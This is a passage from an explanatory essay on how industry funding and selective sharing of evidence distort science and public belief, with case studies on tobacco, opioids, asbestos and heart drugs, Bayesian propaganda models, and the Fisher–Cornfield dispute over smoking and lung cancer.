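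The Center for Indoor Air Research shows how a company can combine distraction with other aims. Seventy percent of the projects its scientific advisers reviewed were about pollutants other than tobacco smoke, while almost two-thirds of those tobacco executives reviewed themselves were about secondhand smoke. Most of the executives' projects measured how much smoke people breathed, not whether it made them ill, which could help the industry argue that exposure was too low to matter.

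### Experts, critics and rules

Companies also need people to spread their preferred findings. They can find an expert who already holds a convenient view and pay for that person's lectures, travel and research until the expert is better known than colleagues who disagree.

Opioid makers drew on a network of respected pain specialists and sponsored courses for doctors. One idea that spread this way was "pseudoaddiction", the theory that a patient who seems addicted may simply need more opioids for untreated pain. It came from a 1989 report on a single patient, and no later study confirmed it. Yet in 2014 a network of clinicians who treat homeless people recommended ruling out pseudoaddiction before diagnosing an opioid problem. Gupta and colleagues think these clinicians may not have known how weak the evidence was.

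Attacks on critics can remove people from a debate or make others reluctant to join it. IARC classified the weedkiller glyphosate as probably carcinogenic in 2015. *How can the integrity of occupational and environmental health research be maintained* (Baur, Soskolne and Bero, 2019) lists ghost-written papers and public relations campaigns against IARC among the tactics industry used in response. Industry also challenged two members of a scientific panel that advised the US Environmental Protection Agency, and one lost their seat. Such a challenge may be justified, since critics can have conflicts of interest too.

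Companies can lobby for a higher standard of proof, which weakens many unwelcome studies at once. Philip Morris was the driving force behind the Data Quality Act of 2000, according to Legg and colleagues. Congress passed it within a spending bill, without a hearing or debate. The act lets companies and other outsiders challenge the quality of the science that federal agencies use. Over the next five years, chemical, food and fossil fuel companies used it to contest minor points in many studies. Each study might have flaws, but the case for regulation rested on all of them together. A companion law from 1998 made researchers' data available on request only if the government had funded the work.

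Companies can also change their demands depending on the evidence. Egilman and Billings, quoted by Legg and colleagues, observe that companies ask for animal studies when only the human evidence shows harm, and for human studies when only the animal evidence does.

### What outsiders can see

All of these methods can leave traces, but each trace may have an innocent explanation.

| Method | Possible trace | Innocent explanation |
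|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | A large research programme avoids the main suspected harm | Other funders already study it |
| Choosing the design | The study is small or short, or uses an odd comparison | A better study would cost too much |
| Withholding results | Researchers register a trial but never report it | Too few patients enrolled |
| Publishing selectively | Published trials look better than those in a regulator's files | Journals prefer striking results |
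| Distraction research | The company answers questions about its product by citing other causes | The other causes matter too |
| Supporting friendly experts | The same few names appear on reviews, courses and testimony | Few people know the subject |
| Attacking critics | One researcher receives many complaints or demands for data | The research has real flaws |
| Raising the standard of proof | The company lobbies for rules that its own studies would fail | Weak evidence does cause false alarms |

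Readers can use many of these traces only if they know who paid for the research. *Is Meat Industry Affiliation Associated With Study Conclusion in Nutrition Research?* examined 500 studies of meat and health. Researchers declared a tie to the meat industry in 78 of them, and in another 99 the reviewers couldn't tell whether there was one. Researchers declared industry funding in 63 studies. In only 33 of those did they declare a conflict of interest, and in only 3 did they report that the funder had played an active part in the design or analysis.

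A declaration can also be false. Georgia-Pacific, which had sold building products containing asbestos, paid for a series of articles that it used to defend itself in lawsuits. Its in-house lawyer was significantly involved in reviewing the manuscripts, yet two of the articles stated that the company had not participated in the study design, analysis or writing. *Ongoing downplaying of the carcinogenicity of chrysotile asbestos by vested interests* (Baur and Frank, 2021) reports that a New York court described the work as "seeding of the scientific literature". Readers could not have discovered the company's involvement in the manuscripts without the lawsuit.

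Clinical trials are more transparent, but not completely. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 industry-sponsored trials. The full protocol, or plan, was available for 359 of them, but the paper's table lists the data as available to others for only 5.

### How large is the funding effect?

The funding effect is the tendency of industry-funded studies to reach conclusions that suit the funder. Researchers measure it by collecting many studies of the same subject, grouping them by who paid, and comparing the studies' findings.

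Barnes and Bero (1998), in *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, examined 106 reviews of secondhand smoke from 1980 to 1995. Two assessors rated the quality of each review without knowing who had written it. Of 31 reviews by authors with ties to the tobacco industry, 29 (94%) concluded that secondhand smoke was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75 (13%). Quality, peer review, topic and year of publication made no detectable difference to the conclusions.

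Those counts give an odds ratio of 94, which fell to 88.4 after adjustment for the other factors. The BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* reported that reviewers with industry ties were 88 times more likely to find no harm. That treats the odds ratio as a relative risk. Reviewers with ties were about 7 times as likely to find no harm (94% divided by 13%). This gap is far too wide to be chance, but the odds ratio is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 16 to 477, because only two reviews with industry ties did not reach the industry's conclusion.

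The effect is smaller in drug research, where it has been measured across many more studies. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) combined 75 papers comparing industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Together these papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

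| Outcome | Industry studies relative to others | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Results show that the product works | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 |
| Results on harms favour the product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 |
| Conclusions favour the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 |
| Conclusions agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 |
| Study has satisfactory blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 |

The first ratio implies that if 60 of every 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 76 of every 100 industry studies would. The figure for harms comes from only four papers and is too uncertain to show whether there is an effect. Cochrane rates the quality of the evidence as moderate for whether products work and low for conclusions.

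The industry studies were better at blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who received which treatment, and no worse on the other standard checks for bias. But those checks cover how researchers carry out and report a trial, so they would not reveal that the company had picked a weak rival drug for comparison or left a second trial unpublished.

Funding can also bias the last step, drawing conclusions from results. *Changing conclusions on secondhand smoke in a sudden infant death syndrome review* describes a review funded by the tobacco industry whose conclusions about secondhand smoke changed. Academic authors keep final approval of what they publish, as defenders of such funding point out, but this is a weak safeguard if the funder can comment on drafts and the authors hope for another grant.

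### What the comparisons cannot separate

A funding effect can arise in at least three ways. A company may have biased the research it funded, chosen researchers who would have reached the same conclusion anyway, or paid for studies of a different question, to which the favourable answer was correct. A simple comparison of industry and independent studies cannot distinguish between these explanations.

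In their study of research on secondhand smoke, Barnes and Bero counted authors as affiliated if they had received tobacco money or taken part in industry-sponsored activities. Some of these authors may have doubted the evidence before any company contacted them, and companies may have contacted them because of those doubts. If so, the 94% figure is a poor guide to how far money changes an individual's opinion, but the companies would still have filled the literature with one side's views. *Experimentation by industrial selection* (2017) describes this kind of selection as a way to bias a community without corrupting any particular researcher.

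In a similar case in the 1960s, the sugar industry paid Harvard researchers for a review that blamed fat, more than sugar, for heart disease. Historians disagree about whether the money bought that conclusion. Zócalo Public Square's *How Powerful Interests Use Science to Sway Public Opinion* notes that the researchers had already published influential work blaming fat. Their main opponent, John Yudkin, blamed sugar and had funding from the dairy and egg industries. The sugar money probably made the case against fat more prominent, but it's less clear that it changed what anyone believed.

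Studies can reach very different conclusions because they ask different questions. *Big tobacco's dirty tricks* cites a 2019 analysis of 94 publications on e-cigarettes, in which 95.1% of the studies without financial conflicts of interest found potential harm, compared with 7.7% of those with tobacco funding. Bias may explain some of that gap. But a tobacco company might ask whether vaping is safer than smoking, while an independent researcher asks whether it is worse than breathing clean air, and the answer to both could be yes.

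In *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, Oostrom (2024) compared trials that tested the same pair of psychiatric drugs but had different sponsors. This was possible because rival companies often test the same two drugs against each other. One pair was Effexor, made by Wyeth, and Prozac. According to ScienceBlog, Effexor came out ahead in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone had funded, but in only 1 of 3 trials with other funding.

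Three trials are too few to prove much about those two drugs, but Oostrom found the same tendency across the available trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics. Oostrom told Health Tech World in *Bias found when drug manufacturers fund clinical trials* that a sponsored drug's apparent advantage over the others in its trial would shrink by about half without the effect of sponsorship. Selective publication explained an important part of this effect, while differences in dose, length, enrolment and the patients' characteristics explained little. Oostrom's finding is stronger evidence of bias than the Cochrane ratios, because the companies could not have got the advantage simply by testing better drugs.

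### When industry research is reliable

Companies have money, data and expertise that are hard to replace. Drug Discovery News reports that more than 60% of clinical trials have industry sponsors, and that Oostrom, who measured the effect of that sponsorship, would keep the sponsors but require them to publish all their results. A manufacturer also knows what is in its product and may hold decades of health records on the workers who make it.

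Scholars disagree about whether collaboration with industry is good for science, partly because they study different things. *What, Me Worry?* reports that specialists in research policy generally find such partnerships beneficial, while almost all philosophers of science find them corrosive, and concludes that each group's view is incomplete. A partnership that produces useful patents may still produce misleading studies of the patented product.

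Outsiders can sometimes repeat an analysis without industry studies to test whether those studies distort the overall evidence. The Cochrane review *Electronic cigarettes for smoking cessation* reached the same conclusions with and without studies funded by tobacco and vaping companies. The test works only if enough independent studies remain. One manufacturer sponsored about two-thirds of the randomised trials of negative pressure wound therapy, which uses suction to help wounds heal. *Negative pressure wound therapy* found the available data insufficient to determine how that sponsorship had affected the evidence.

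A company's reasons for doing the research also matter. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* combined animal experiments on drugs that lower cholesterol. Independent researchers reported larger benefits than industry-funded researchers did, the opposite of the usual funding effect. Favourable conclusions were still more common in the industry-funded studies (18 of 19, against 21 of 28), though chance could explain that difference.

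The estimates may be smaller because a company loses money when a flattering animal experiment leads it into an expensive human trial that fails. Exxon's climate projections fit this explanation because managers planning decades ahead had little use for a wrong forecast. Research a company needs for its own decisions may therefore be more reliable than research it uses to persuade others, but outsiders often don't see the internal research until a court orders its release.

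## Can true but selected evidence mislead people who reason correctly?

In 1954 the tobacco companies' research committee published "A Scientific Perspective on the Cigarette Controversy", a pamphlet that reached almost 200,000 people, including journalists, doctors and policy makers. In it the committee played up favourable research and questioned the rest. It is hard to tell from history how much such selective sharing achieved, because smoking was already popular, including among doctors and legislators, and the companies also gave money to politicians. Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, therefore built a computer model that includes only the evidence and the people who pass it on.

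### The model

Scientists in the model choose between two options, such as two treatments. Everyone knows that option A works half the time. Option B is new and works slightly more often, but at the start the scientists know only that it is either slightly better or slightly worse than A. Each scientist begins with a random credence, the probability they give to B being better. Those with a credence above 50% test B a fixed number of times each round. The others use A, which produces no evidence about B. Scientists then update their credences by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence, using their own results and those of colleagues who share data with them. A run ends when every scientist is more than 99% sure that B is better, or when all of them have stopped testing it.

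Policy makers also follow Bayes' rule, but they run no tests and influence nobody. They start out sceptical, with an average credence of 25%, and each listens to a set number of scientists. A propagandist who wants them to prefer A watches all the scientists and passes on only the results in which B did badly. The propagandist invents no results and never contacts the scientists, so the model covers what outsiders come to believe but not delays to the scientific consensus itself.

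### A worked example

Suppose that B works 55% of the time, that it would work 45% of the time if it were the worse option, and that each study has 10 trials. To see how a study with k successes should change someone's mind, divide the probability of that result if B is better by its probability if B is worse. The answer is the factor by which the study multiplies the odds that B is better:

(0.55 ÷ 0.45)^(2k − 10) = (11/9)^(2k − 10)

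Seven successes multiply the odds by (11/9)^4, or about 2.2. Five successes leave them unchanged, and three divide them by 2.2. Even though B is better, on average 26% of honest and competent studies will have four or fewer successes and so point the wrong way.

It is easier to count in steps, where one step up multiplies the odds by 11/9 and one step down divides them by it. If 20 scientists all test B and get almost exactly the expected mix of results, the round looks like this:

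| Successes out of 10 | Studies | Steps per study | Total steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | −6 | −6 |
| 3 | 1 | −4 | −4 |
| 4 | 3 | −2 | −6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 5 | +2 | +10 |
| 7 | 3 | +4 | +12 |
| 8 | 1 | +6 | +6 |
| 9 | 1 | +8 | +8 |

The 20 studies add up to 20 steps, which multiply the odds by about 55. A policy maker who started with a credence of 25%, or odds of 1 to 3, and saw each study once would reach odds of about 18 to 1, or a credence of 95%. The five unfavourable studies add up to −16 steps, so a policy maker who saw only those would drop from 25% to 1.3%.

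Policy makers in the model hear from both the scientists and the propagandist. Each scientist they listen to contributes one step on average, because the expected number of successes is 5.5 and 2 × 5.5 − 10 = 1. If a policy maker listens to 10 scientists, they gain 10 steps but lose 16 to the propagandist, so their confidence that B is better falls from 25% to 9%. Over many rounds, this policy maker becomes nearly certain that B is worse, while the scientists become nearly certain that it is better. A policy maker who listens to all 20 scientists rises only to 43% in this round.

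Unfavourable studies, those with 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 successes, move belief 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 steps away from the truth respectively. Their probabilities are 0.03%, 0.4%, 2.3%, 7.5% and 16%, so the average loss is 0.79 steps per study, or 15.8 steps for 20 scientists. A policy maker must therefore listen to at least 16 of the 20 for belief to move towards the truth on average.

With 100 trials per study, two scientists are enough to outweigh the propagandist. Only about 13% of studies now point the wrong way, but each of those is more convincing, so the propagandist's total stays at about 16 steps. An average honest study is worth 2 × 55 − 100 = 10 steps, so two are worth 20.

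### What helps the propagandist

Weatherall and colleagues' simulations, which included between 4 and 50 scientists, fit this arithmetic. Policy makers were harder to mislead when studies were larger, when B was better by a wider margin and when they listened to more scientists. It should be easy for a propagandist to mislead people about medicine, because patients vary so much that studies of the same treatment often disagree.

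More research can make matters worse if a policy maker hears only about the extra scientists' unlucky results, even when those scientists do good work. A policy maker who listens to 10 scientists in a field of 12 moves 10 steps toward the truth each round and 9.5 steps away from it. In a field of 20, the policy maker still moves 10 steps toward the truth but 15.8 steps away.

A long scientific debate can also harm policy makers. The philosopher Kevin Zollman found that scientists who share data with fewer colleagues take longer to agree but are more likely to agree on the right answer, because one run of bad luck does not discourage all of them. But if the propagandist's influence makes the evidence that policy makers see misleading on average, each extra round tends to move them further from the truth. In simulations with 5-trial studies and a 55% success rate, policy makers did better when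 all the scientists shared data and agreed quickly. With 20 trials and a 70% success rate, slower agreement was better because it gave policy makers more time to learn.

In biased production, the propagandist runs honest tests of B and publishes only the studies in which B looks worse than A. This strategy works best when the propagandist splits the work into the smallest possible studies. Suppose a company can afford 50 trials. A single study of 50 usually favours B and goes unpublished, so the company gains only about one step on average. Five studies of 10 gain it four steps. Fifty studies of one trial each gain it 22.5, because B fails in 45% of them and the company reports every failure. Ten independent scientists running 10 trials each supply only 10 steps in the other direction, so the company could outweigh them with half as many trials. No journal would print fifty single-trial studies,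 but the company can make its studies as small as editors will accept.

Weatherall and colleagues conclude that selective sharing is often the better strategy, especially in a large field with small studies. It costs little, and nobody can dismiss the results because of who paid for them. Academics have a reason to run small studies because they are under pressure to publish often, so they unintentionally supply the propagandist with material.

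### The even-handed journalist

A journalist can have a similar effect without meaning to mislead anyone. From 1949 to 1987, the US Federal Communications Commission required broadcasters to cover controversial subjects in a balanced way, which in practice meant giving each side roughly equal time. Weatherall and colleagues replaced the propagandist with a journalist who is the policy makers' only source and who reports one result for B and one against it each round.

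In the example above, a favourable study adds 3.55 steps on average and an unfavourable one subtracts 3.03, so a balanced pair adds only about half a step. Two studies chosen at random add two steps. Raising a policy maker's belief from 25% to 95% takes about 20 steps. That is one round if the journalist reports everything, ten rounds with random pairs and nearly forty with balanced pairs. In the simulations, balanced reporting never made policy makers' beliefs more accurate and often slowed them greatly, though they still moved towards the truth.

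That last result depends on there being only two possibilities. *The Best Paper You'll Read Today* (Mohseni, O'Connor and Weatherall, 2023) models readers who learn from the news how often events of different sizes occur, and who assume the news is a fair sample. Suppose a quantity averages 1, with a standard deviation of 1, and the public regards 0 as normal. A journalist who gives equal space to values above and below 0 will lead readers to put the average at about 0.4, however long they read. The public's existing mistakes can make this worse, because they affect which value counts as normal. When readers also tend to reject evidence that conflicts with their beliefs, balanced reporting can polarise them.

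One alternative is to give each position space in proportion to the evidence for it. *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism* (Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch, 2020) discusses this approach for public debates. A journalist who uses it has to know how strong the evidence for each position is, and few journalists are experts in the subjects they cover.

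### Industry inside the scientific community

Nobody in these models interferes with the scientists. *The Problem of Intransigently Biased Agents* (Holman and Bruner, 2015) models a drug company in a network of doctors who share results. In one version, an established drug works 51% of the time and the company's drug works 50% of the time, but the company reports figures averaging 53% for its drug. These figures are exaggerated rather than true but selected, and they represent the many ways a trial can be biased.

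If all the doctors prescribe the better drug, only the company produces new data on the other one. Its drug looks better and better until one doctor switches to it. That doctor's patients then do worse than the company's figures predict, and colleagues gradually return to the better drug as they see these results. The cycle repeats, so the doctors never settle on the better drug permanently. In a set of simulations with six doctors, they used the better drug 42% of the time when most of them shared results with only some of the others, and 63% when everyone shared with everyone. Contrary to Zollman's result, more sharing helped here, because fewer doctors had to spend time testing the company's claims.

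The doctors did much better in a second version, where they gave less weight to any source whose results were too far from what they expected. When the company exaggerated by 8 percentage points, doctors who trusted every source equally almost never came to prescribe the better drug, but doctors who could adjust their trust prescribed it 80% of the time. Small exaggerations were harder to detect than large ones. In some runs, a few doctors kept trusting the company because its earlier data had shaped their expectations.

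Their real example is diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic oestrogen that doctors gave to pregnant women to prevent miscarriage. By 1954 four randomised trials with more than 2,000 women had failed to show that it worked, yet doctors wrote roughly 100,000 prescriptions a year throughout the 1960s. Many relied on a free reference book whose entries came from the manufacturers and did not mention the contrary evidence until 1969. Leading specialists had rejected the treatment long before then, so the companies delayed a change in medical practice much more than they delayed a consensus among researchers.

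An industry can also influence researchers without exaggerating anything, through industrial selection, which means funding scientists whose methods already give favourable results. *Experimentation by industrial selection* illustrates this with drugs for irregular heartbeats. Such heartbeats often come before sudden death in people who have had a heart attack, so in the 1970s many cardiologists expected suppressing them to save lives. Bernard Lown of Harvard, who proposed the idea, warned in 1979 that the drugs could also disturb the heartbeat, and his group judged the drugs by how many patients died. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle instead counted irregular beats, which took days or weeks, while a study of deaths took years.

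The companies funded researchers who counted beats, and they arranged for Morganroth to chair a conference on how the US Food and Drug Administration should evaluate the drugs. Morganroth had held the same views before any company paid him. When Winkle found signs of deadly side effects and began more rigorous studies, the companies cancelled his contracts. By the mid-1980s even researchers without industry money were counting beats.

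A large trial supported by the US government then counted deaths. It included only patients whose irregular beats had responded to one of the drugs, the people who should have benefited most if the theory were right. *Preliminary report* (1989) found that after an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo. Estimates of total deaths from these drugs range from tens of thousands to hundreds of thousands. Several researchers with industry funding helped lead the trial, which fits the claim that nobody had bought their opinions.

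The model behind this argument has 20 scientists, each with a method that makes the drug look somewhat better or worse than it is. Scientists retire at random, and newcomers are more likely to learn the methods of those who run many experiments. Suppose ten laboratories run 75 experiments each, and four of them use a method that makes the drug look better than it is. A newcomer has a 40% chance of learning that method. If a company pays for 100 more experiments at each of those four, the chance rises to 700 out of 1,150, or 61%, even though no scientist has changed their mind.

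In the simulations, the community reached the right answer less often as industry spent more, and a neutral funder that rewarded productivity made the problem worse. Industry money had no such effect if everyone used the same method. But communities with varied methods often reached the wrong answer even without industry money, so the model does not show that companies are to blame whenever a field adopts a bad measure.

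There were other reasons for the delay over heart drugs. The cardiologist John Hampton recalled in the James Lind Library in 2015 that he and his colleagues tested one of them, lorcainide, in 1980. Nine of the 48 patients on the drug died, compared with one of the 47 on placebo. Chance would produce a gap that large only about 1.5% of the time, but they had set out to study heart rhythm and dismissed the deaths as bad luck. Several journals rejected the paper, which did not appear until 1993. Hampton blames medical fashion and journals' preferences. The manufacturer had dropped the drug for commercial reasons unrelated to the trial. Industrial selection may have helped to create the fashion, but cardiologists also had an obvious reason to like a cheap, quick measure backed by a plausible theory.

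### Do the policy makers really reason correctly?

Policy makers in the selective sharing model count some studies twice, once when they hear from the scientist and again when the propagandist repeats the result. Weatherall and colleagues defend this by arguing that repetition makes evidence more influential. That is true of real people, but counting a study twice is not correct reasoning. When the team reran the simulations without double counting, they found a similar pattern, though the propagandist had less influence. In the worked example, a policy maker who ignores repeats needs to listen to 9 of the 20 scientists instead of 16.

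A more serious objection is that the policy makers treat the propagandist's studies as if nobody had selected them. David Manheim raised the possibility of adjusting for this in a comment on the paper, and Weatherall and colleagues accept that policy makers could sometimes do it. The adjustment can reverse the result. Suppose a policy maker sees only the five unfavourable studies in the table, but knows that scientists ran 20 and that the propagandist passes on every unfavourable one. If B were worse than A, about ten of the 20 should have been unfavourable. A study has a 73.8% chance of being missing if B is better and a 49.6% chance if B is worse, so each of the 15 missing studies multiplies the odds that B is better by 1.49.

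The 15 missing studies together multiply the odds by about 400, and the five visible ones divide them by about 25. The policy maker's credence therefore rises from 25% to 84%, while a trusting reader of the same five studies would drop to 1.3%. Selected evidence need not mislead a person who also reasons correctly about how it was selected.

To correct for selective evidence, people need to know roughly how many studies exist and which of their sources are selective. They rarely have this information, and the tobacco companies hid which sources were selective by working through professors who seemed independent. O'Connor and Weatherall also found, in another model, that some sensible-looking rules for discounting unreliable sources can leave a group permanently divided.

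Distraction research is harder to correct for, because each inference can be sound. Freeborn and O'Connor give the example of someone who thinks it 60% likely that sugary drinks lead to obesity and 40% likely that inactivity does. If this person learns that obesity has increased, they should raise these figures to 77% and 52%. If good research then proves that inactivity is a cause, sugary drinks are needed less to explain the increase, so their figure should fall to 63%. The person has made no mistake, but would have reached a different view if someone had paid for equally good research on sugar.

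The scientists in the selective sharing model never respond to the propagandist, whereas real scientists write reviews. A review of the studies in the table would show 110 successes in 200 trials. A reader who knew that this total included the five unfavourable studies would learn nothing from seeing them again.

### From the models to history

Weatherall and colleagues say that modelling alone cannot establish that selective evidence delayed action on smoking. They argue that historians have shown what the companies did, that the model shows this could have worked, and that together these findings give "strong reasons to believe" the companies' conduct was an important cause of the delay.

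This argument is stronger for some harms than for others, because the propagandist in the model relies on studies that reach the wrong result by chance. By 1964 all seven cohort studies of smoking and lung cancer had found a link, so the companies had little to select and relied more on dissenting experts, other possible causes and demands for further proof. The model fits secondhand smoke much better. The US Surgeon General estimated in 2006 that living with a smoker raises a non-smoker's risk of lung cancer by 20 to 30%, and a small study can easily miss an increase of that size.

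Lewandowsky, Pilditch and colleagues (2019), in *Influence and seepage*, came closer to a historical test by giving simulated scientists the actual global temperatures from 1950 to 2017. All began with a 1% credence in climate change. Most judged the trend over 15 years, while a minority of contrarians looked at only three years and also read every trend as cooler than it was. Using only three years of data did not sustain denial without that second bias. When contrarians made up 3% of the community and of its discussions, they had almost no effect on the other scientists. Minorities that were larger or took up more of the discussion delayed the scientific consensus but never prevented it. The simulated public eventually agreed with the scientists even when 20% of the messages it received were contrarian, but remained undecided when half were.

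The simulated public, however, accepted climate change much later than real Americans, who already accepted it about as widely in the late 1990s as they did when the model was published. Lewandowsky and colleagues suggest this may be partly because their model left out political loyalties and how much people trust different sources.

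## How much of the delay did industry cause, and how much was honest disagreement?

Nobody can observe what would have happened without the companies' campaigns, so historians look for indirect evidence. For smoking, this includes the reasons independent scientists gave for their doubts and what happened in a country where the companies behaved differently.

The American statistician Jerome Cornfield and five colleagues made an early attempt to separate industry influence from honest disagreement in their 1959 review of the evidence on lung cancer. Zwahlen (2009), in *Cornfield on cigarette smoking and lung cancer and how to assess causality*, quotes their view that the same evidence would generally seem beyond dispute for a new product that "did not support a large industry, skilled in the arts of mass persuasion". They may have been right, but a new product also has no devoted users, so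 the comparison doesn't isolate the industry's influence.

Richard Doll later told a House of Commons committee that the resistance came partly from doctors' own smoking and the novelty of epidemiology. He also said that many doctors expected a true cause to be present in every case, so they thought that lung cancer in non-smokers ruled out cigarettes as a cause. The historian Virginia Berridge reproduces his evidence in *The Policy Response to the Smoking and Lung Cancer Connection*.

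### When did researchers agree about smoking?

The historian Robert Proctor dates the scientific consensus to the mid-1950s. He says tobacco companies then kept calling for more research to delay regulation (Medical Xpress, *Tobacco companies obstructed science, history professor says*, 2007). Colin Talley, Howard Kushner and Claire Sterk argued in 2004 that a legitimate scientific controversy lasted until the Surgeon General's report of 1964.

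Historians on both sides have ties to the lawsuits. Proctor has been an expert witness in tobacco cases. Talley and Kushner had worked for law firms that defended the companies, though Berridge notes that they later withdrew their support for the industry's legal positions. The date of scientific consensus matters in court because, according to Proctor, the companies' lawyers excuse the companies by arguing that scientists could not prove the risk until fairly recently. He says the lawyers also argue that every smoker knew the risk, which puts the blame on the smoker.

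Scientific consensus that smoking causes lung cancer seems to date from about 1957. In November 1953 a British government panel found a "strong presumption" that smoking caused the disease, but it was very cautious about Doll and Hill's estimates of the risk. By 1957 researchers had the results of two large cohort studies, and expert bodies in Britain and the United States had called smoking a cause.

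The tobacco companies announced their campaign in January 1954, so it could have delayed agreement among researchers by at most about three and a half years if they agreed in 1957, or ten years if they agreed only in 1964. The actual delay it caused was probably much shorter in either case, because researchers spent part of that time waiting for people in the cohort studies to die, and some of the doubts came from people who had thought hard about the evidence.

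### Fisher's alternative

Ronald Fisher had done more than anyone to establish the randomised experiment. He thought Doll and Hill had made a good case for further investigation, and objected publicly only in 1957, after the *British Medical Journal* called for publicity about the danger of smoking. In *Cigarettes, Cancer, and Statistics*, Fisher (1958) argued that if A and B go together, A may cause B, B may cause A, or something else may cause both. Assigning A at random rules out the last two explanations, but nobody could make a thousand randomly chosen teenagers smoke thirty cigarettes a day.

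Fisher therefore wanted researchers to test two other explanations. One was that early lung cancer might cause a slight irritation that made people want the comfort of a cigarette. The other, which he thought more plausible, was that some genes might make people more likely both to smoke and to develop lung cancer.

Fisher had some evidence that genes affected smoking. In letters reprinted in Fisher (1959), *Smoking. The Cancer Controversy*, he reported that 12 of 51 pairs of identical male twins in Germany had distinctly different smoking habits, compared with 16 of 31 fraternal pairs. Critics answered that identical twins might copy each other more. Fisher then obtained data on British female twins, including 27 identical pairs separated at or soon after birth. Only 4 of those 27 pairs differed, compared with 5 of 26 identical pairs raised together.

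This was a good reply on the twins, but Fisher had no evidence that the genes that led people to smoke also gave them lung cancer. He conceded that genes could not explain why the disease had become so much more common within a few decades, and said he had never expected them to. He attributed the rise partly to better diagnosis and partly to the growth of cities.

Fisher also argued that if smoke reaching the lungs caused cancer, smokers who inhaled should have had more of it. In Doll and Hill's first study they had less. He obtained the original counts and calculated that, if inhaling made no difference, about 445 of the men who inhaled should have had lung cancer. Only 399 did, and he suggested sarcastically that the researchers had discovered how to prevent the disease.

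Doll and Hill suspected that patients had misunderstood the question about inhaling, and they did not ask it in their later survey of doctors, who would have understood it. Fisher was right to complain about the omission, because in 1958 the patients' answers were a real anomaly. According to Berridge, researchers later showed that all cigarette smokers inhale, even if unconsciously, so the answers were a poor guide to how much smoke reached the patients' lungs.

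Fisher smoked, disliked official campaigns about personal habits, and was a paid adviser to the Tobacco Manufacturers' Standing Committee, which British companies set up in 1956. Any of these might explain why he took up the subject, but they don't affect whether a gene could produce the observed difference in lung cancer, and other statisticians could work that out independently.

### Cornfield's reply

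Cornfield and his colleagues worked it out in 1959. Suppose smoking is harmless and a hidden trait multiplies the risk of lung cancer by k. If a share p₁ of smokers and a share p₀ of non-smokers have the trait, smokers will appear to have this relative risk:

(p₁k + 1 − p₁) ÷ (p₀k + 1 − p₀)

Suppose smoking doesn't affect the risk of lung cancer, but a trait more common among smokers does. However much the trait raises the risk, the ratio of smokers' risk to non-smokers' risk must be smaller than the ratio of the trait's frequency in the two groups. Smokers had about nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers, so the trait would have to be more than nine times as common among smokers. If 10% of non-smokers had it, more than 90% of smokers would need to have it, and even if every smoker did, it would have to multiply the risk by 81. Heavy smokers had about 60 times the risk, so fewer than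 2% of non-smokers could have the trait. If the share was close to that limit, nearly all heavy smokers would need to have it.

Fisher never replied to Cornfield's argument. Schield (1999), in *Simpson's Paradox and Cornfield's Conditions*, points out that Fisher's German twin figures differ by a factor of only about two. The figures also compare two kinds of twins, so they don't give the ratio that Cornfield's test requires.

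Researchers did look for a trait common enough among smokers to explain their higher rate of lung cancer. Abraham Lilienfeld, one of Cornfield's co-authors, asked people about their emotional lives. The answer that best distinguished smokers from non-smokers was that they very often felt like smashing things for no good reason. Eighteen of 903 smokers gave that answer, compared with 7 of 903 non-smokers. That ratio of 2.6 is much too low to explain the difference in lung cancer.

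The epidemiologist Jan Vandenbroucke, whom Schield quotes, says the lesson of Cornfield's argument is that plausible candidates for such a trait are hard to find when the relative risk is large. The argument does not prove that none exists, but after 1959 a sceptic could no longer reasonably answer just that some unknown factor might be responsible, and needed to suggest one that could be strong enough.

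### Other doubts, some of them useful

Mark Parascandola's history of the debate, *Skepticism, statistical methods, and the cigarette* (2004), describes a substantial number of senior statisticians and epidemiologists who, like Fisher, worried about the quality of the evidence. Statistical methods were new to medicine, and some of these critics feared that untrained investigators would misuse them. They wanted explicit standards for deciding what causes a disease, but disagreed about what the standards should be. Epidemiologists would have needed to debate those standards at some point even if the tobacco industry had not been involved.

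Joseph Berkson of the Mayo Clinic doubted the cohort studies because they linked smoking to so many diseases. In Hammond and Horn's study, smokers had 94 more deaths from lung cancer per 100,000 men a year than non-smokers, and 363 more from coronary artery disease. They also died more often of ulcers and cirrhosis. Berkson found it "quite incredible" that smoking could cause all of this and suspected that the studies shared a flaw, such as recruiting unusually healthy non-smokers. Cornfield and his colleagues answered that this advantage should fade with time, but the link with lung cancer grew stronger later in the study.

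Berkson was wrong about lung cancer, but Poole argues in *On the Origin of Risk Relativism* that Berkson's logic was sound, since either the studies were badly flawed or smoking caused many diseases. Smoking did turn out to cause many diseases. Cornfield's group had played down the diseases other than lung cancer by comparing ratios. Smokers died of lung cancer at 10.7 times the rate of non-smokers, but of coronary disease at only 1.7 times the rate. Bad temper, with a ratio of 2.6, seemed strong enough to explain the difference in coronary deaths.

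Cornfield's algebra also implies a limit that he and his colleagues overlooked. To explain why a disease is more common among smokers, a hidden cause must also be more common among them, and by more percentage points than the disease. Over the 44 months of Hammond and Horn's study, about 3.2% of smokers and 1.9% of non-smokers died of coronary disease, a gap of 1.3 points. Bad temper was only 1.2 points more common among smokers, so it could not account for the gap in deaths.

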